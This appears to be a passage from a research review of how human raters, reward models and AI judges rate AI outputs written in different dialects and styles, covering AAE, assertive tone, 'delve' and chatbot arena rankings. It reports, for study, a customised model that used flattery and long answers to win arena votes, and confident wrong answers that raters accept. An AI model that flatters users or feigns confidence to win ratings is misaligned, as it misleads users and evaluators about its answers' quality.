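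Comments from the AAE speakers in Basoah's experiment support all three. One wrote that the AAE agent sounded "like they don't know how to speak proper English", which suggests a low opinion of the dialect. Another thought it "sounds like a joke and not natural". A third disliked the idea of an AI using AAE at all, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. The most common remark, in about 16% of comments, was that the standard agent was easier to understand. That figure also includes comments that it seemed more educated or confident, so it mixes ease of reading with status.

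Considerable evidence indicates that dialect imitations vary in quality and that speakers notice. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to convert 100 standard sentences into African American English, and native speakers preferred the same method's versions 74% to 79% of the time. In *DialectLLM* (2026), speakers of six other varieties, including Australian and Nigerian English, compared two dialect versions of an assistant's replies. The more popular version won 53% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the variety, while the other won at most 8%. An experiment that uses only one imitation could therefore get a very different result with a better one.

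Models also get the grammar of AAE wrong in ways that a speaker might notice. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared interviews with AAE speakers to imitations by three models. Per 10,000 sentences, the speakers used "ain't" about 85 times, Google's Gemma 2 about 254 times and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini less than once. The speakers used habitual "be" about 30 times and the models between 5 and 14. The models' imitations often told stories of absent fathers, gangs and poverty. A model that writes an answer directly in AAE may therefore also change the answer's content, which is why Finch and colleagues had models translate finished replies.

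Sandoval and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against blaming lower trust on bad imitation. They had 228 Black Americans read the start of an interview or a tweet, followed by a continuation from either the original speaker or a model. Readers weren't told which it was, and rated statements about it from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). For interviews in African American English, they agreed more that the continuation sounded like something a Black American would say when it came from GPT-4o-mini (1.01) than when it came from the real speaker (0.39). They mostly disagreed that the models' versions mocked Black speech, although they rated Llama 3's tweets as slightly mocking.

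On average, readers disagreed that interviews with real AAE speakers sounded mocking, but less strongly (−0.88) than they did for public radio interviews (−1.47). They also disagreed less strongly that they would be offended if a chatbot said the same thing (−0.78 against −1.48). Bad imitation can't explain these gaps, because real people said these words. The differences could come from a low opinion of AAE or from discomfort at hearing it from a chatbot, although the two sets of interviews also covered different topics.

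Bad imitation probably explains why heavy, respelled AAE did so badly. It is a less convincing explanation for light AAE, which scored below standard English in the text chatbots even though the raters found it grammatical and faithful to the original meaning. It seems more likely that raters felt light AAE didn't suit a chatbot's role, and the large gap in ratings of fitness for the role supports this. That feeling may partly reflect habit, because people rarely meet a chatbot that uses AAE. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) had models continue conversations with AAE speakers without telling the models which variety to use. The models used typical AAE grammar in 5.0% to 7.5% of their turns, and the real speakers in 14%.

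Bias against AAE may have affected any of these results, but none of the experiments isolates it. The students preferred the Black voice, which suggests they weren't hostile to Black speech in general. They may still have had a low opinion of AAE grammar, since they rated that voice highest when it read standard English.

### A design that would separate them

To tell the three causes apart, researchers would have to vary both who wrote the dialect text and who readers think wrote it. Fluent AAE speakers would write one set of answers and a model another, each with a standard version of the same content. Half of the readers would see every text labelled as a person's work, and the other half as a machine's. The table shows how many points lower readers would rate the AAE version than the standard one if only one cause were at work and its effect were one point.

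| Cause | Speaker's text, labelled human | Speaker's text, labelled machine | Model's text, labelled human | Model's text, labelled machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against the variety | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad imitation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Variety doesn't belong in a machine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In practice, the causes would probably act together. For example, if the AAE versions lost 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 points across the columns from left to right, bias would account for 0.2 points, the machine label would add 0.3 and the poorer imitation would add 0.4. Basoah and colleagues tested only the last column, where any of the three causes would produce a penalty.

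Readers who think a machine wrote a text may find its AAE fake even if an AAE speaker wrote it. In the table, this would count as a feeling that AAE doesn't belong in a machine, so researchers should ask readers how authentic each text seems. They would also have to check that both versions express the same degree of confidence.

### Users are not raters

Most of these studies measure users' trust, preference or other impressions. They don't test whether a paid rater would mark a correct answer as wrong, or as less helpful, because it was in dialect. Basoah and colleagues hid the answers, so participants couldn't mark them. A person may find AAE out of place in a quiz and still recognise a correct answer written in it. Nearly all the people who judged AAE spoke it or knew it well, whereas a rater may know little of the dialect and find it harder to read.

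No published study appears to have had outside raters score the correctness of matched AI answers in a standard and a non-standard variety. The nearest equivalent concerns the sound of speech. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) paid 320 people online to score recordings of four Americans and 20 Japanese learners of English reading the same five English sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some recordings had gone through speech-synthesis software, but those in the table were human voices with only the noise removed.

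| What raters scored | English-speaking raters: American v Japanese accent | Japanese-speaking raters: American v Japanese accent |
|---|---|---|
| How natural it sounds | 4.28 v 2.75 | 4.23 v 3.33 |
| How human-like it sounds | 3.95 v 2.89 | 4.00 v 3.65 |
| How natural it sounds as native speech | 3.96 v 2.51 | 4.18 v 2.78 |
| How natural it sounds as non-native speech | 3.96 v 2.91 | 3.54 v 3.10 |

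Every group scored the Japanese accent lower, even when asked how human-like a real human sounded. The size of the gap depended heavily on the question's wording. Among Japanese-speaking raters, it was 0.90 points for "natural" but 0.35 for "human-like". English speakers showed a larger gap for "natural", at 1.53 points. Raters could take "natural" to include "free of a foreign accent", and they could similarly count dialect when asked to score an answer's general quality. Some of the Japanese readers had weak English, so halting delivery may account for part of the gap.

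## Which registers do raters over-rate?

People who check AI outputs for mistakes miss more of them when the text sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reported this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, which appears to describe the first experiment on AI outputs to take its hypothesis from research on attitudes to language. They cited accent studies, including Lev-Ari and Keysar's experiment on trivia statements, and asked whether raters judge a model's accuracy by its tone.

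### Assertive and complex answers

The researchers had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Before most requests they inserted one of four instructions, which the raters never saw. These were to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short, simple words as if writing for a child, and to use long words and technical terms as an expert might. Including a baseline with no such instruction, this produced 1,500 outputs.

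Paid raters, all native English speakers, marked errors in each output and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A different group gave overall scores from 1 to 5. Because an instruction might change how many mistakes a model really makes, Hosking and his co-authors also checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows how many outputs contained a factual error according to each group. It leaves out refusals, which made up 24% of the outputs under the cautious instruction.

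| Hidden instruction | Raters found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The cautious outputs were wrong half as often as the assertive ones by the researchers' count, but three times as often by the raters' judgments.

The researchers' percentages come from about 50 to 60 outputs per row, so the difference they found between cautious and assertive text could be chance. The researchers also knew the hypothesis and could probably often guess each output's instruction from its tone. The raters' figures are more reliable because they come from several times as many outputs. It seems safe to say that raters overrated the accuracy of assertive text, but by how much is uncertain.

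Complexity did not have the same effect on raters, who found factual errors about equally often in simple and complex text. The researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex text. Expert-sounding vocabulary did hide repetition, which raters noticed in 3.2% of the complex outputs and the researchers in 15.2%. The effects of tone and vocabulary may differ because an uncertain sentence prompts a rater to look something up, while a long word doesn't.

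Assertive outputs also got better overall scores. Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. The first figure probably overstates the effect of tone, because raters answered the question "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and an answer is persuasive partly because it is good.

Raters' general impressions of an output also affected their fact-checking. As an attention test, the researchers sometimes showed them an output written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch didn't make the facts any less accurate. Overall scores depended only weakly on factual errors and far more on whether the model had refused to answer.

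In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji deliberately put faults into the answers that raters judged. The raters judged answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Raters with this preference would over-rate fluent but false answers and under-rate correct answers in clumsy English.

If raters reward assertiveness, training on their ratings should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found some sign of this in Meta's Llama 2, which was trained more intensively on human preferences than the other models and sounded more assertive at the same quality score. The models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

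### Confidence and hedging since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with current models. Today's models make fewer mistakes than those of 2023, and the mistakes that remain are probably harder to spot. Raters who can't check an answer might rely on its tone even more, but that is a guess.

Newer experiments have mostly studied users. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI and decided turn by turn whether to accept its contribution. They accepted 59% of its wrong turns when it didn't hedge. With hedges on only the wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the AI instead hedged according to its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and the changes in acceptance were no longer statistically significant.

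It is sensible to trust a hedged answer less when the hedges mark real doubt, as the researchers' hedges did, but it is a bias when confidence is unrelated to accuracy, as when a hidden instruction sets the tone. The 59% is the more worrying figure because it shows how readily people accept a wrong answer that carries no warning. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports the same problem in languages other than English.

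AI judges may instead favor hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a widely used dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "likely" and "suggests", as the rejected ones. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones. Some of this preference may be deserved, since hedging is often accurate when a picture is ambiguous.

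So users of newer systems still seem to mistake confidence for accuracy, but it's unclear whether paid raters still miss more errors in confident text. Even less is known about technical language. The complexity instruction combined technical terms with long words, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of jargon. The raters also weren't specialists, who might recognise misused jargon that impresses non-specialists.

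### Length and formatting

Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena, provides many more judgements. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the same kind of formula as reward models to turn the votes into a ranking.

In 2024 the site's operators noticed that some small models ranked surprisingly high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they added style to the formula:

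probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + style effect))

The style effect depends on how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 (20/1,020, or 0.02). It then puts the features on a common scale and fits the style effect and the models' strength scores to the votes together. A model that wins mainly with long answers loses part of its strength score, because the style effect accounts for those wins.

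Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival beats it 56% of the time. Formatting mattered more when LMSYS left length out of the calculation, and the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so it is hard to tell whether voters were responding to the length or the lists.

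After the adjustment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader stayed the same.

This evidence doesn't prove that voters over-rated long answers, because length can be part of quality. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The adjustment removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to lengthen answers without adding anything useful and see whether people still preferred them. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until answers began to repeat themselves, which could also mean either that raters favored length itself or that the longer answers were better.

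### The chatty model

In 2025 the site extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Candidates with standard accents outscore equally good candidates with non-standard accents by about the same margin in the average hiring experiment, but Arena's comparison did not keep the content equal.

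Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked for an insult ("Roast me"). Visitors may also ask for cheerful answers more often in casual conversation, where factual errors matter less.

The site had already had a public dispute over style. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena score for one of them, Maverick. The newsletter thezvi quotes the announcement, which gives a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version differed from the one people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental", but readers weren't told that the public model might perform differently.

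The site then released more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than those of other models, with frequent emoticons. A reader quoted in thezvi complained that nearly every answer opened by praising the user, and that simple questions could get replies of more than 1,000 words.

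This style is far from the formal prose that evaluators usually treat as neutral, and it won votes. The experimental version ranked second, and the public version later entered at 32nd. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version only to fifth. Either the adjustment missed much of what voters liked, such as the flattery, or the two versions also differed in substance. Arena's later adjustment for tone and emojis also lowered the experimental version's rank. The Decoder warns that score differences between models are often marginal, so the 30-place gap overstates the difference between the two versions.

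Informality alone doesn't seem to lower ratings. Visitors to a chat site rewarded the chatty Llama's very informal register, while most of the AAE speakers in Basoah's experiment preferred standard English from a machine. The two groups had different tasks, but the registers also differed. The Llama kept standard grammar, and its style isn't associated with a stigmatised group.

### Do raters like "delve"?

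Raters might also over-rate individual words. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that suddenly became common in medical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. One possible cause is that raters preferred answers with such words during training.

To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the words and one with none. They asked 201 people in India which they preferred. Overall there was no significant preference, but when an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, readers chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. The researchers suspect that people had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. The pairs weren't ideal, because forcing a word into a text can make it worse. For example,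 one abstract claimed that its findings "surpass previous knowledge".

Juzek and Ward (2025) changed the method in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 from before and after training on human preferences, and scored each word by how much more the later version used it. "Nuanced" scored highest, at more than 80 times its earlier rate. They then had the later version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords and paired the highest-scoring abstract with the lowest-scoring one of similar length. They removed any that contained "delve" or other notorious words.

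Companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained. In 52.4% of them, readers picked the abstract with more of the words that the model uses unusually often.

Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, even though the same people judged many pairs and there were only 30 pairs. Their other analysis accounts for this repetition, but the p-value they report for it compares the preference with zero rather than with 50%. That analysis also gives 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the result is only 1.5 standard errors from an even split and could be chance.

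If the preference is real, a reward model would put the high-scoring abstract ahead by ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1, compared with 0.36 in the earlier dialect example. Juzek and Ward argue that training can magnify slight preferences, and they may be right. But that can hardly explain the overuse of "nuanced", the most overused word, because readers chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and they think the word may have stood out to readers, as "delve" had.

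So neither experiment shows raters favouring "delve", though the second gives weak evidence that they favour less conspicuous words of the same kind. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. This would be a form of over-rating and could explain any such preference, but they haven't tested it.

### African English and machine prose

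In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern proposed a different explanation in The Guardian. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and that African workers who trained ChatGPT passed the habit on. The idea spread quickly, but nobody has shown that it's true.

Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and did not find them especially common in any variety. This is a weak test for a rare word, because each country's sample has only about a million words. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a much larger collection of online news. Across all countries, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words between 2018 and 2022. At that rate, the smaller corpus would contain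 one or two examples per country. In the news collection, the phrase was most frequent in Asian varieties, such as Malaysian and Indian English, rather than in Nigerian or Ghanaian English.

Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence doesn't support Hern. The evidence gives no reason to single out Africa, but Hern compared Nigeria with Britain and the United States, and Nigeria could be well below Malaysia and still above both. News is also a different register from business writing.

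Even a clear difference in frequency wouldn't show that raters caused the habit. Developers rarely publish who their raters are. Juzek and Ward tested mostly African participants without a comparison group from elsewhere, so the slight preference they found may have nothing to do with African English. And one borrowed word wouldn't make a model's English African. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), the linguist Christian Mair argues that the American standard is the only dominant English left in models' formal output.

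In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang explains the resemblance between his writing and ChatGPT's without appealing to raters. He describes preparing for a national exam that rewarded balanced sentences, linking words and impressive vocabulary. This was the formal English of the British Empire, preserved in schools. He argues that models learned from books and official documents in a similar style, so the two resemble each other because they have a common origin. This is plausible, but it's based on one person's schooling.

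The evidence that people mistake this kind of English for a machine's is stronger, though still mostly anecdotal. A client told Olang that a proposal he had laboured over sounded "a little like it was written by ChatGPT". In a 2024 post that drew more than 17 million views, the investor Paul Graham said he took the word "delve" in an email as a sign of ChatGPT. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school, and another user pointed out that people who learn English mainly from books use more bookish words. The conference reviewers Lepp and Smith interviewed drew a similar inference from ornate phrasing.

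Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a Trinidadian, had written his own story, but the dispute does not show that his variety of English prompted the suspicion.

These cases suggest that raters can over-rate a word and then under-rate it within a few years. "Delve" may once have made a writer seem well read. After readers began to associate it with chatbots, they held it against both machines and people who had always used it.

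### Lenient ratings of stigmatised writers

Raters can also be too generous to writers from a group that others look down on. In 1998 Kent Harber published an experiment in which White undergraduates commented on poorly written essays, supposedly by a fellow student. They criticised the content less when they believed the writer was Black, but were no more lenient about grammar and spelling. Harber thought this difference pointed to a social motive, because critics can soften their judgement of an argument, which is a matter of opinion, while a misspelling is plain to everyone.

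Later studies found the effect only under some conditions. In 2012 Harber and colleagues asked 113 White schoolteachers to comment on a weak essay. The teachers were more lenient when they thought a Latino pupil had written it. When they thought the pupil was Black, only teachers who felt poorly supported at their school were more lenient. The same year, the psychologists Alyssa Croft and Toni Schmader linked withholding criticism to evaluators' concern about appearing racist.

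These results seem to contradict the harsher grades described earlier, which Georgia graders gave to essays with AAE features and teachers gave to a child they took to be Black. The task may explain the difference. Harber's students believed that the writer would read their comments, while the Georgia graders marked anonymous exams. The Georgia essays also differed in language, while Harber's differed only in the supposed author. In the British accent surveys, people who cared more about not seeming prejudiced likewise gave higher ratings, but to every speaker.

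Employers check raters' work, so someone scoring an AI answer in AAE may worry about how a low mark will look, even though there is no writer to offend. Such a rater might score the content generously and still mark down the language. No published experiment appears to have tested this on AI outputs. A test would need separate scores for content and language, because the two effects could cancel out in a single overall score.

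## Do reward models and AI judges prefer the standard variety?

Reward models usually score an answer lower after software has converted it into African American English (AAE), but the results are mixed for AAE written by people. AI judges more often mark down dialect, slang and second-language phrasing, though hardly at all when the answer is arithmetic or code.

### Seventeen reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of reward models. It used 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a benchmark that has two answers to each request, with the better one labeled. Rule-based software converted the requests and answers into AAE. Ten rules change the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and ten respell words to show pronunciation. Then 17 publicly available reward models scored both versions.

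The models were slightly worse at picking the better answer in AAE. On average, they picked it 78% of the time in standard English and 74% in AAE. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, significantly for 12. One model correctly chose 5 as the answer to 45 divided by 9, but switched to 22.5 when the right answer read "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5."

All 17 models also scored the standard version of an answer higher than the AAE version, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. These values aren't comparable with those from hiring experiments, because tests on matched pairs usually divide the average gap by the spread of the gaps within pairs, not by the spread of the ratings. If Mire and colleagues calculated d this way, the standard version would score higher in roughly 67% to 85% of pairs.

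### How much of the gap comes from bad translation?

When the researchers repeated the comparison on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets with standard English paraphrases, the consistent preference disappeared.

| | Answers converted by software | Pairs written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Models that favoured standard English | 17 | 6 |
| Models that favoured AAE | 0 | 9 |
| Models with no significant preference | 0 | 2 |
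| Range of d (positive favours standard) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average d | 0.68 | −0.07 |

The three models that most favoured AAE were chat models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The researchers had to calculate these models' scores from how much that training had changed the probability of each text. Among the 12 ordinary reward models, five favoured standard English, five favoured AAE and two had no significant preference.

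Unnatural translation could explain much of the difference between the two columns. AAE-speaking students had rated samples of the respelling software's output at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. Those samples were social media posts, and some of the converted chatbot answers look worse. "Manage any negative feelings" became "manned any negative feelings", and "euthanize" became "ufenize". "I cannot fulfill that request" became "I cannot fulfill no request", which in AAE means the speaker can't fulfill any request.

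A program that estimates how closely a text resembles AAE gave the better answers an average score of 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after. Human-written AAE averaged 0.39. So the software made the answers odd without making them much more like AAE. The respellings also resemble the heavy AAE that students rated badly in Finch's chatbot experiment.

The human-written pairs have the opposite problem. The AAE tweets were spontaneous, but paid workers wrote most of the standard versions afterwards, so here the standard English might read like a translation. These pairs may therefore hide a preference for standard English, while the other set may exaggerate it. Tweets also aren't answers to a request, so the researchers had to leave the request blank, and it's unclear what a reward model's score means in that case.

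Artificial dialect may also understate a problem rather than exaggerate it. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which AAE features inserted by rule harmed models' reasoning much less than AAE versions written by people. That research tested reasoning, though, and its results may not apply to how models score answers.

As a control, researchers could add meaningless misspellings to the standard answers at the same rate as the respellings in the AAE ones. If reward models marked both sets of answers down equally, the penalty would be for odd spelling rather than for dialect.

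Even if reward models do penalize AAE, that wouldn't prove the penalty came from raters. Mire and colleagues ran the same program on the public preference data used to train these models, and the averages were only 0.05 to 0.08, so raters had evidently seen very little AAE. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. It may have learned a bias against AAE from that text, or it may handle unfamiliar text badly.

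### Replying to AAE in AAE

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models accept AAE more readily when the user writes in it, and found little difference. The standard answer led by an average d of 0.62 when the request was in standard English and 0.57 when it was in AAE. Every model still favoured the standard answer. These figures depend on the same conversion software, so the size of the lead is doubtful, but the software can't easily explain why the dialect of the request mattered so little.

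Language models also tend to favor standard English when they predict text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models a passage in AAE, and all six assigned a higher probability to a standard English continuation than to an AAE one. When the models had to choose between the two, most chose standard English more often (Phi-4 did so 60% of the time), but Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time.

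A standard-English reply to an AAE question may suit the user, since most of the AAE speakers in Basoah's experiment preferred a standard-English agent. But some users want a reply in their own variety, and training with reward models like these would make a chatbot less likely to give one.

### Changing the question instead of the answer

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) varied the dialect of the question and kept the answer fixed. Ten reward models from three developers scored the correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems, each worded once in standard English and once in AAE.

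The effects were small, and their direction depended on the task. For programming problems, an answer scored 0.43 points higher after the standard question. After the AAE question, it scored 0.14 points higher for planning problems and 0.08 points higher for logic problems. Maths showed no significant difference. None of these effects had a d above 0.25. Five models gave significantly higher scores after standard questions, three after AAE questions, and two showed no difference. Effects for individual models were sometimes larger, with a d of up to about 0.4 when calculated from the test statistics Yang reports.

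Yang concludes that reward models have incoherent dialect preferences, but the score gaps behind that conclusion could be largely arbitrary. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers to the same question people will prefer. Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction, so the model could add five points to every answer to one question and still predict the same choices. Training therefore doesn't determine how scores for one question should compare with scores for another, or with scores for the same question in different words. Such gaps would matter little when a language model learns by comparing its own answers to a single question, though they could matter if a developer used a fixed pass mark.

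The two papers are compatible, because Mire's main results concern the dialect of the answer and Yang's the dialect of the question. Mire's finding that an AAE request barely changed the standard answer's lead even fits Yang's small effects. But Yang's results don't show whether reward models penalise answers in AAE. Mire's results leave open how large the penalty would be in natural AAE, and measuring it would require AAE speakers to write answers to real requests.

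Yang also had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Items that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than items that appeared only in standard texts, such as "regardless" (d = 0.27, or 0.24 for AAE alone). The words also differ in meaning, and "calculate", another standard item, is a strange answer to that question in any dialect, so the gap may not reflect a preference for dialect.

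### What models infer about the writer

Much of the current interest in AI and dialect goes back to *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024), in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise test for language models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models read tweets in AAE or standard English and described the writers. The models linked negative words such as "dirty" and "lazy" more often with AAE, although nobody had mentioned race. The bias also affected their judgements about jobs and crime, and neither larger models nor training on human feedback removed it.

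Later researchers found similar associations in other languages. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch street language with many words from Surinamese and Moroccan languages. Both the models and 83 Dutch participants associated its words with people from migrant families, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. The paper also describes work by Bui and colleagues (2025), in which models associated German dialect speakers with being uneducated and careless, and these associations affected simulated hiring decisions.

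Kondapally and colleagues tested whether comparing two texts makes the bias worse. Three models rated 2,019 AAE tweets and their standard paraphrases from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models saw one text at a time, they rated the standard versions higher on almost every positive trait. Articulateness had one of the largest gaps (d = 0.59 to 0.69). When the models saw both versions side by side, most of the gaps grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini.

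These tweets make up most of the human-written set that Mire's reward models scored. People wrote both versions, so faulty software can't explain the lower ratings. Yet the reward models had no consistent preference between the two versions. The results probably differ because the models were rating different things. Kondapally's models had to rate how articulate or sophisticated a tweet was, and many people use "articulate" to mean roughly "speaks standard English". A reward model gives one overall score, which may depend more on other qualities. The paraphrases may also be more formal than the tweets, in which case part of the gap is due to register.

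The side-by-side result matters because developers often have AI judges choose between two answers, and a test that scores each answer separately could underestimate the bias in that choice. Kondapally and colleagues also trained one model to give each AAE tweet the same score it had given the standard version. This reduced the gap for about half the traits, but less reliably when the model was given both versions together.

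### How AI judges mark informal and second-language writing

Grading an answer is closer to what a rater of AI outputs does than describing the person who wrote it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, had two models mark answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing. The researchers wrote a correct answer to each question, then three versions with the same content in a different style. The instructions told the models not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English. They did so anyway in the essays:

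| Change to the essay | Points lost out of 10, Llama 3.3 | Points lost out of 10, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Second-language phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In maths and programming, no change of style lowered the average score by more than 0.4 points. An answer that ended "boom x = 4" got nearly full marks, presumably because a model can check whether x is 4. This fits the suggestion from the British lawyers' experiment that style should matter most when quality is hard to judge. But the maths answers were so plainly correct that a slight penalty might not have shown. There were also only 20 essays, and rewriting a formal argument in slang can easily make it vaguer.

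*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) compared AI judges with people. Each email in the study had two versions with the same content, one written by a learner of Japanese and one rewritten by a native speaker. Each of 1,536 Japanese people rated the writer of one email on a five-point scale, and six models rated the writers of 145 pairs of emails.

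| Lower rating for the learner | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Status (intelligent, competent, educated) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) | 0.49 | about 0.22 |
| Fluency (fluent, clear, precise) | 1.11 | 0.95 |

All six models rated learners lower on all three measures. GPT-5.4 penalized them about as much as people did on competence, where the accent penalty is also largest, but much less on warmth. The models' ratings also varied with the learners' first language, while people's ratings did not vary significantly. Orita and colleagues suggest that people react to the writer as a foreigner, while models react to details of the text. That may be right, but each email had only four or five human raters, who disagreed with one another, so a real difference between groups of learners would have been harder to detect in their ratings.

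*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports a related pattern in English essays. The AI marker made larger errors on non-native writers' essays than on native writers' when it correctly identified the writer's background, and smaller ones when it didn't. Essays that reveal the writer's background probably differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that recognising the background caused the errors.

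The penalty for second-language writing nearly disappears when the grammar is correct. In *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 504 conference papers in styles typical of native and non-native academic writers, without adding mistakes. Six AI reviewers scored both versions. Five gave the native version the higher score slightly more often, but none of the differences was significant. The reviewers could tell the styles apart. When the researchers told three of them to give weight to linguistic style, those three favoured the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

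Confident wording made a much bigger difference. The researchers also produced a confident and a cautious version of each paper, and all six reviewers favoured the confident one, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the cautious one.

This resembles the way people over-rate assertive answers, but most of the effect was a penalty for caution. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, which a reader could fairly take as a sign that the authors doubted their results. However, the AI ratings of image descriptions in the previous section slightly favoured hedged answers, so AI judges don't consistently penalise hedging.

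### Unfamiliar text

People tend to rate speech lower when it is hard to follow. The nearest equivalent for a language model is *perplexity*, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. Yang found that all nine models tested were worse at predicting AAE than standard English, so AI judges might rate AAE lower for a similar reason.

Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, explains only part of a similar bias between languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven AI judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer whether or not it was right. In the judge analysed most closely, preference for an answer correlated only modestly with its perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4). English answers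 kept an advantage even when the answers in the other language were equally easy to predict.

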